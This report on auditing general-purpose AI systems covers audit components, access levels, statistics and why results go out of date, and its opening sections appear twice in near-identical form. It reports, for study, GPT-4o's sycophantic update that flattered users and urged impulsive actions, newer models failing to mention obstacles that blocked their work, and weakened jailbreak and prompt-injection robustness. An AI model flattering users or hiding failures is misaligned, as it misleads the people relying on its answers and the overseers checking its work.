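# Auditing general-purpose AI systems for performance, non-discrimination and safety in human use

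## What an audit of a general-purpose AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a documented check of the system, or of claims about it, against stated criteria. An auditor carries it out so that people who cannot inspect the system themselves can rely on the result. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, food and consumer products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than many of these.

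A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many tasks its maker did not list in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example. The same technology also runs inside other companies' products, often under another name, where it may draft letters, sort job applications or answer questions about welfare benefits.

### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often unclear. They define a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture needed to compute with them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the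 parts. Under these definitions, the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, is part of the system, not the model.

Sources draw the line between a model and a system differently. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, count a model with nothing added as a system. Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*), a model becomes a system only once it has further components, such as a user interface. Both groups of researchers agree that the parts around a model strongly affect how it behaves, which matters more to an auditor than the difference in definitions. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks by itself but may be able to when its system prompt contains the documentation for attack software.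 A new system prompt can therefore be enough reason to repeat an audit.

The distinction can also determine who is to blame. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because the components they had built around the model had elicited the material.

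The provider makes and serves the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision. The AI Act defines both terms in *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, but a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name is called a "downstream provider". For auditing purposes, "deployer" describes such a company well enough, since it doesn't control the model either.

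### The parts of an audit

A small example helps. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) contains the written instructions for a chatbot that answers questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. They tell the chatbot to rely on Indiana's policy manual, to ask about the user's circumstances, and to add a warning to any answer that could affect the user's eligibility. Suppose a state agency puts a chatbot like this on its website and hires an auditor. (The audit and its figures are invented.)

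The *object* of the audit is the exact thing under test, which here is a named version of the model together with the agency's instructions, the current edition of the manual and the web page around them. The *criterion* is the standard the object has to meet, and the auditor writes it down before testing. In this audit, at least 90 per cent of answers must agree with the manual. The *test* is the procedure. The auditor draws 400 questions from the agency's call records, asks the chatbot 200 in English and 200 in Spanish, and has two caseworkers mark every answer against the manual. The *evidence* is the record of the test, which consists of the 400 transcripts, the marks and the settings. The *conclusion* is that 372 answers, or 93 per cent, were correct, so the chatbot meets the criterion. The *date* is the day of the test.

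The date of an audit matters because the provider or the agency may change the system the following week. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and they use "validity period" for the time during which readers may treat the conclusion as valid.

What evidence an auditor can collect, and so what the audit can conclude, depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts access into levels, including these:

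- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and sees nothing inside the system.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each word of output.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine everything, including the parameters, and can train the model further.

In the benefits example, the agency can show the auditor its own instructions and manual, but it probably has only black-box access to the model.

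### Evaluations, benchmarks and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit usually contains evaluations, and adds a criterion and a conclusion that outsiders can use. However, Sharkey and colleagues also count evaluations that have no settled standard as auditing, because standards for AI safety are still emerging. Sources also disagree about independence. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) makes it part of the definition of auditing, while *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) includes a company's internal teams among its auditors.

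A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark close to the example. An AI agent receives the eligibility rules for a benefit, questions a user in as few turns as possible, and predicts whether the user qualifies once it is ready. A high score would be a fair reason to try a model for benefits work, but it would not show whether the agency's own chatbot, with its own prompt and manual, answers people in Indiana correctly. Companies can also tune a product to a well-known benchmark. Vadlamani and colleagues recall a 1990s dispute in which the firm Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of doing this with a test of Java software.

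Monitoring is measurement after a system has gone into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines it broadly as any tracking, evaluation or data collection, which may be continuous. An agency that counts complaints about its chatbot every day is monitoring the chatbot. The count becomes part of an audit when somebody compares it with a criterion and reports the result to others.

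### What "general-purpose" changes

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the performance of a system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. These definitions work for software that reads X-rays, but the same article describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve "a variety of purposes", which leaves no single purpose to measure performance against. The agency gave the benefits chatbot a purpose, but the model it runs on has none. In practice, somebody has to pick a use and test the system for it, and the result applies to that use.

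Many products also use the same model. Mökander and colleagues write that a single company typically trains and releases the model and many others adapt it, so its risks are hard to judge without knowing where it will be used. An error about household income rules does no harm in a tool for writing poems. Averages over all uses do not help much either. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same models in vastly different ways, and an overall figure for toxic language, for example, may describe neither group.

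Finally, the deployer does not control the model. The agency can rewrite the model's instructions, but the provider decides when to change or withdraw the model, and may do so after the audit. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model or system the company builds on.

### Auditing in three layers

Mökander and colleagues offered an early answer to these problems in 2023, proposing to split the work into governance audits, model audits and application audits. A governance audit examines the provider's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit, done after initial training and before release, examines what the model can and cannot do. An application audit examines the intended function of one product built on the model and the product's effects over time. The results of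 each audit inform the others. For example, if a model audit found that the model handles Spanish badly, the auditor of the benefits chatbot would know to test it with questions in Spanish.

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, a later version of the proposal, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) respond to the objection that audits should cover only applications, since that is where the harm occurs. They agree that some risks appear only in the application, but argue that others, such as those that come from the choice of training data, are easier to manage at the source, and that a provider should take precautions at the stages it controls. I think their reply succeeds, though it leaves open the cost of three coordinated audits.

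## What an audit of a general-purpose AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a documented check of the system, or of claims about it, against stated criteria. An auditor carries it out so that people who cannot inspect the system themselves can rely on the result. Company accounts, food and consumer products have long had outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than many of these.

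A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many tasks its maker did not list in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example. The same technology also runs inside other companies' products, often under another name, where it may draft letters, sort job applications or answer questions about welfare benefits.

### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often unclear. They define a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture for computing with them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.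 The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, is therefore part of the system, not the model.

Sources differ on whether a model alone counts as a system. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, says it does. Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only once it has further components, such as a user interface. This difference matters less to an auditor than the strong effect of those components on the model's behaviour, which both groups of researchers recognise. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks by itself but may be able to when its system prompt contains the documentation for attack software. A new system prompt can therefore justify repeating an audit.

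The distinction can also decide who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the material.

The provider makes and serves the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision. The AI Act defines both terms in *Article 3*, available on the European Commission's website. Under the Act, a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name is a "downstream provider". This report calls such a company a deployer because it doesn't control the model, which puts it in much the same position as a deployer for auditing purposes.

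### The parts of an audit

A small example helps. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) contains the written instructions for a chatbot that answers questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Under these instructions the chatbot relies on Indiana's policy manual, asks about the user's circumstances, and adds a warning to any answer that could affect the user's eligibility. Suppose a state agency puts a chatbot like this on its website and hires an auditor. (The audit and its figures are fictional.)

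The *object* of the audit is what the auditor tests, which here is a named version of the model, the agency's instructions, the current edition of the manual and the web page around them. The *criterion* is the standard the object has to meet, and the auditor writes it down before testing. Here, at least 90 per cent of answers must agree with the manual. The *test* is the procedure, in which the auditor draws 400 questions from the agency's call records, puts 200 to the chatbot in English and 200 in Spanish, and has two caseworkers mark every answer against the manual. The *evidence* is the record of the test, which consists of the 400 transcripts, the marks and the settings. The *conclusion* is that 372 answers, or 93 per cent, were correct, so the chatbot meets the criterion. The *date* is the day of the test.

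The date of an audit matters because the provider or the agency may change the system the following week. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and they use "validity period" for the time during which readers may treat the conclusion as valid.

What evidence an auditor can collect, and so what the audit can conclude, depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several levels, including these:

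- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and sees nothing inside the system.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the system picks its words.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine the whole system, including the parameters, and can train the model further.

In the benefits example, the agency can show the auditor its own instructions and manual, but it probably has only black-box access to the model.

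### Evaluations, benchmarks and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit usually contains evaluations, and adds a criterion and a conclusion that outsiders can use. But Sharkey and colleagues also count evaluations with no settled standard as auditing, arguing that standards for AI safety are still emerging. Sources also disagree about whether auditors must be independent. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) makes independence part of the definition of auditing, while *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) counts a company's internal teams as auditors.

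A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark close to the example of the agency's chatbot. An AI agent receives the eligibility rules for a benefit and questions a user, in as few turns as possible, until it is ready to predict whether the user qualifies. A high score on BeNYfits would be a fair reason to try a model for benefits work, but it would not show whether the agency's own chatbot, with its own prompt and manual, gives correct answers to people in Indiana. Companies can also engineer a product to do well on a known test, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case.

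Monitoring is measurement after a system has gone into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines it broadly as any tracking, evaluation or data collection, which may be continuous. An agency that counts complaints about its chatbot every day is monitoring it. The count becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a criterion and reports the result to others.

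### What "general-purpose" changes

The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition works for software that reads X-rays, but the same article says a general-purpose AI system can serve "a variety of purposes", so there is no single purpose to measure its performance against. The agency gave the benefits chatbot a purpose, but the model it runs on has no such purpose. Somebody therefore has to pick a use and test for it, and the result holds for that use.

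Many products also use the same model. Mökander and colleagues describe how a single company typically trains and releases a model and many others adapt it, which makes the risks hard to judge without knowing where it will be used. An error about household income rules does no harm in a tool for writing poems. Averages over all uses don't help much either, because teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same models in very different ways, as Vadlamani and colleagues note. An overall figure for toxic language, for example, may be accurate for neither group.

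The agency can rewrite the instructions it gives the model, but the provider decides when to change or withdraw the model itself, and may do so after the audit. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model or system the company builds on.

### Auditing in three layers

In 2023, Mökander and colleagues offered an early answer to these problems by proposing to split the work into governance audits, model audits and application audits. A governance audit examines the provider's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit examines what the model can and cannot do, after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines one product that uses the model, including its intended function and its effects over time. The results of each audit are used in the others.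 For example, if a model audit found that the model handles Spanish badly, the auditor of the benefits chatbot would know to test Spanish questions.

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, a later version of the proposal, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) argue against auditing only the applications, where the harm occurs. They accept that some risks appear only in the application, but say that others, such as those from the choice of training data, are easier to manage at the source. This limited claim seems right, since an agency in Indiana could hardly correct a provider's training data.

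The proposal has gaps, some of which its authors acknowledge. It leaves open who should do the auditing and how to ensure that anyone acts on the findings. It also places the model audit before release, although providers keep changing their models afterwards.

### Six categories for systems in use

NIST's report has a more detailed list for the period after release. In it, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Vadlamani and colleagues then turned each category into a type of audit. The last column of the table shows how these audits apply to the benefits chatbot.

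| NIST category and its question | Type of audit | A check on the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? | Functional | Do answers still agree with the manual after a rule change? |
| Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Operational | Does the chatbot stay online and load the right edition of the manual? |
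| Human factors: is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Human-AI interaction | Do applicants notice a wrong answer, or act on it? |
| Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Safety and security | Can a user talk the chatbot out of its instructions? |
| Compliance: does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Compliance | Does it meet privacy and equal-treatment rules? |
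| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Large-scale impact | Do fewer eligible households apply than before? |

Some categories are more mature than others. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion at NIST's workshops than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Vadlamani and colleagues say that there are no good benchmarks for how people and AI systems work together, and that it is unclear where to start.

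### Performance, non-discrimination and safety in human use

Performance is how well the system does the task that a particular deployer gives it. Non-discrimination means that the system does not treat or serve people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Safety in human use concerns how the system affects people who rely on it or are subject to its decisions. For instance, they may act on wrong answers or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues list emotional dependence among the risks that arise from the interaction itself.

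A system can pass on one of these and fail on another. Suppose that, of the chatbot's 372 correct answers, 194 came from the 200 English questions and 178 from the 200 Spanish ones. Accuracy is then 97 per cent in English and 89 per cent in Spanish. The chatbot still passes on performance, with 93 per cent overall, but it fails any criterion that requires equal accuracy in the two languages, because people who ask in Spanish get a wrong answer more than three times as often. These figures don't measure what happened to the people who got the 28 wrong answers, so the auditor has to study the users to find out. One may have phoned the office and lost ten minutes, while another, wrongly told she was ineligible, may never have applied.

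Even one of these headings can include two conflicting criteria. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a narrow tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica found a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants, where the rate is the share of people who did not reoffend that the tool had marked as high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. A later analysis with an auditing tool called AVOIR supported both claims. The dispute was about which criterion to use, so an auditor has good reason to state the criterion before the test.

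### Reading the numbers

The result on a sample of questions can differ from the result on every possible question because of which questions happened to be drawn. This difference is called *sampling error*. AI systems add further randomness because they can answer the same question differently on a second try. For a share $p$ of correct answers among $n$ independent questions, the typical sampling error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.3 percentage points for 93 per cent of 400 questions.

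A *confidence interval* turns that into a range. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For the chatbot, the interval runs from 90.5 to 95.5 per cent, just above the 90 per cent criterion. With 100 questions and the same score, it would run from 88 to 98 per cent, and the auditor could not rule out a true score below the criterion. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors that arise if the caseworkers marked badly or the call records left out the hard questions.

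An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, not how certain we can be that it exists. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary within the groups. If people with the chatbot average 14 points on a quiz about benefit rules, people without it average 12, and the standard deviation is 4, then $d = 0.5$. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

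The *false-positive rate* of a test is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Researchers commonly accept a rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, an auditor who runs 20 independent comparisons on a faultless system has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy falls from 93 to 90 per cent and the auditor repeats the test with 400 new questions. At the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate, the comparison would detect the fall about one time in three. The auditor would need about 1,350 questions in each round to detect it four times in five.

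## Why an audit result goes out of date

An audit result describes a system on the day of the test, but people keep using the system for months afterwards. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, defines "temporal validity" as the period during which a result still accurately describes what the audited identifier returns. An identifier is the name that a deployer's software sends to the provider to choose a model, for example "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". The date at the end makes this a pinned identifier, which is meant to return the same model every time.

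A result can go out of date for several unrelated reasons. The table applies them to the benefits chatbot from the previous section.

| Cause | Example | What the agency can see |
|---|---|---|
| Version drift: the provider changes how it serves the same model | A fault on some of the provider's servers spoils a few answers | Usually nothing, because the name stays the same |
| Product drift: the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name | Requests for the audited model now go to its successor | An announcement, if there is one and the agency reads it |
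| New instructions, filters or tools | The agency shortens the chatbot's instructions, or the provider adds a safety filter | Its own changes, but not always the provider's |
| New users or uses | More people ask their questions in Spanish | The shift in its own records, if it looks |
| A new yardstick | Somebody publishes a new way to talk chatbots out of their instructions | Published attacks, but rarely what a model saw in training |

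### The same model, served differently

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is an unusually detailed account of version drift. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip and through several sellers, and aims for the same quality everywhere. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve the models made some answers worse.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was a bug that sometimes removed the most probable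 next word from the model's choices.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the loss of quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Another reason was that each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked random.

An average would also have hidden how unevenly the harm was spread among users. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted requests peaked at only 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic. Two auditors testing the same model on the same day could therefore have got different results if they had bought access from different sellers, which is a good reason to record the seller in the audit.

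Researchers have known for some time that the models behind AI services change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how each handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. The comparison covered only three months, and those models are now outdated. The study also did not establish how such changes affect audit results that people already rely on.

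### One fairness audit, repeated after a year

Facchini studied that question with a correspondence test, which submits cases that differ only in a signal of group membership. The prompt assigns the model the role of an experienced venture capitalist, describes a young company, and names the founder and the founder's university. The model replies with one line stating whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros.

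Within each comparison, the business stayed the same and only the founder's university and name (with matching pronouns) varied. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. A model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

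Facchini ran the test on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026, with models from five providers and 248,400 calls in all. The main measure was the elite-education premium, the extra money that founders from elite universities receive, expressed as Cohen's d. Facchini used the premium as a large, measurable effect and checked whether it persisted. Facchini does not argue that the premium is unfair, and education is not a legally protected characteristic.

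Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, was still available under its old identifier a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The table gives some of the nine effects the audit measured. A positive number means more money for the first group.

| Comparison, gpt-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite v. other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
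| Female v. male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French v. White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese v. US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British v. US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In a joint test, the nine effects taken together shifted by more than would be expected by chance (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a combined shift at least this large would occur about five times in a thousand.

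It is harder to say which effects changed, because the answer depends on whether one counts calls or founders' names. When each of the 5,400 answers counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite premium from 0.47 to 0.37 is statistically significant. The name-level test is stricter because there are only 36 names, and it matters if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about founders in general and not just these 36. No single effect was significant at name level after a correction for testing nine effects at once. The French effect came closest, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.131 after it.

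This is weak evidence that the individual effects stayed the same. At the name level, the study could reliably detect only changes of 0.18 or more in the elite premium, and the observed change was 0.10. Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.20 in the elite premium, but not in the French effect.

The October run gives some idea of how much the model ordinarily varies between runs. The elite premium hardly moved in those five weeks, which makes the change over the year seem more likely to be real. But Facchini reran each model only once, and one repeat is too few to estimate that variation.

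In 2025 the software did not store the name of the model that answered, and no billing record for gpt-4.1 survives from that time, so the only evidence of which model was used is the program code that made the calls. Even with perfect records, the outputs could not have shown whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or quietly replaced it. Facchini therefore claims only that the outputs returned under that identifier had changed.

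Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than gpt-4.1 did in a year. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although its name stayed the same, and this change did pass the corrected name-level test. It answered 420,000 euros 4.7 per cent of the time in September and 28.2 per cent in October. With only one repeat, Facchini cannot say whether the change was lasting or noise. This may not matter much to a deployer, since in either case the September figure poorly described the model's behaviour in October.

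### A new model behind the name

Product drift is easier to document. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash would go to gemini-3.8-flash, so a deployer could keep sending the old name and get the new model. Providers have since retired two of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025. A third is no longer available on the hosting service used for the test, and OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth, gpt-4.1, on 14 January 2027.

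When a model is no longer available, its deployer will usually move to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each original model with its successor, and in all four pairs the nine effects, taken together, differed between the two models. In three of the pairs, the difference could also reflect the year that passed between tests, because only OpenAI's two models were available for testing on the same day.

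When a new model replaces an old one, bias can shift from one part of a decision to another, as it did between two DeepSeek models. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about 30,400 euros more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave funded elite founders only 9,400 euros more, but funded elite founders 33 points more often. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the gap had shrunk by more than two thirds. But if rejected founders are counted as receiving zero, the average gap more than doubled, from about 31,400 to 75,100 euros.

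For Mistral's models, the gap in euros fell slightly from the old model to the new one, from 24,100 to 19,700, a change that could be due to chance. Cohen's d nevertheless rose from 0.23 to 0.51, because it divides the gap by the variation in the amounts, and the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor who reported only d would therefore conclude that the bias had roughly doubled.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

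A provider can also retrain a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of the best-known case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, since its launch the previous May. For each update, OpenAI trains the model on good example answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

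Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the thumbs-up data probably made the problem worse.

Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-launch evaluation for it. It launched the update because it gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight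 than the testers' impressions.

The rollout started on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later wrote that launching had been the wrong call, and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

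An audit of ChatGPT completed on 23 April would have been wrong about the product two days later and roughly right again the following week. Outsiders had little warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. The case also shows that repeating an old test is not always enough. OpenAI did test the new version, but none of its tests measured the thing that had changed. ("Testing what people do with the system" explains how researchers measure sycophancy.)

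### Better on some tests, worse on others

Even when a developer announces a successor model, it can do better than the old one on some tests and worse on others. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

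The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the same system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and quotes OpenAI's statement that the new models had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In response, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

An overall alignment score would hide these changes. For the benefits chatbot, getting worse at handling obstacles could matter more than getting better at simulated office work. If the chatbot failed to open the policy manual and answered from memory without saying so, the applicant would have no reason to doubt the answer.

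### Instructions, filters and tools

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced how often the model failed to report obstacles. The same model can therefore report obstacles more reliably in one product than in another.

Anthropic ran into a similar effect in spring 2026. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had complained for weeks that the tool was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

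- On 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which sets how long a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save computing costs by deleting old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
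- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The short-answer instruction had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test.

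None of these changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to connect directly to the models. An auditor who tested the models through the API in March could have correctly reported that nothing was wrong, while people using Claude Code got worse answers from the same models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been transparent, and pointed to its published explanation. The company had told users about the lower effort setting inside the product when it made that change, but it could not have told them about a bug it had not yet found.

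Facchini counts changes to safety filters and default settings as version drift when the provider makes them without renaming the system. Recording these changes separately still helps an auditor, because deployers make such changes too. The benefits agency can keep a dated log of its own prompts, manuals and tools, but it depends on what the provider publishes about its own filters.

A safeguard can also change between the last outside test and the launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for cyberattacks after a problem came to light. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly check that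 version, and its earlier findings applied to a configuration OpenAI no longer meant to use.

When a provider changes the model and the software together, an auditor may not be able to tell which change caused a difference in results. OpenAI updated its Codex software alongside GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the two together completed computer-use tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol set-up. A deployer who adopted only the new model might not get the same speedup.

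### New users and new uses

An audit result can go out of date because the people using the system change, even if the system itself does not. In our invented audit, the benefits chatbot was 97 per cent accurate in English and 89 per cent accurate in Spanish, and it passed because half of the questions were in English. If nine out of ten questions later came in Spanish, overall accuracy would be 89.8 per cent, just below the criterion, and the chatbot would fail.

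A use can also become common after the provider has designed its tests. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in such a conversation than in one about a spreadsheet.

Facchini's last wave suggests how much an audit result can depend on the task. Six models each judged six kinds of business, from logistics software to second-hand children's clothing. For five of the models, the elite premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for one business as for another. The sixth model's premium was slightly below zero for one business. The models judged the businesses in a fixed order, so some of this variation may reflect change during the run. Still, a fund that had audited its system on education start-ups and then moved into healthcare would have little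 basis for quoting the old figure.

Deployers can detect this cause more easily than providers can, because they hold the records of who asks what. The agency in Indiana could count the languages and topics in its transcripts every month without the provider's help.

### A changed yardstick

An audit result can go out of date even when the system and its users stay the same, because people discover new attacks. Suppose an auditor tries every known way of talking the benefits chatbot out of its instructions, and none works. A month later, somebody publishes a new one that does. The chatbot was just as vulnerable on the day of the audit, but the auditor's conclusion covered only the attacks known at the time. Improvement against one kind of attack is also weak evidence of improvement against others. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against prompt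 injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Yet the next version was less robust against jailbreaks.

Published test questions can also end up in training data, because providers train models on large amounts of text from the internet. A model trained on the questions can score well without having become better at the task. Facchini's test now has this weakness, because the paper prints the prompt, the names and the universities in full. Anyone who repeats it on a model trained after November 2026 will have to consider whether the training data included it. A deployer can seldom check this, because it cannot see the training data, but it can keep some of its own test questions private.

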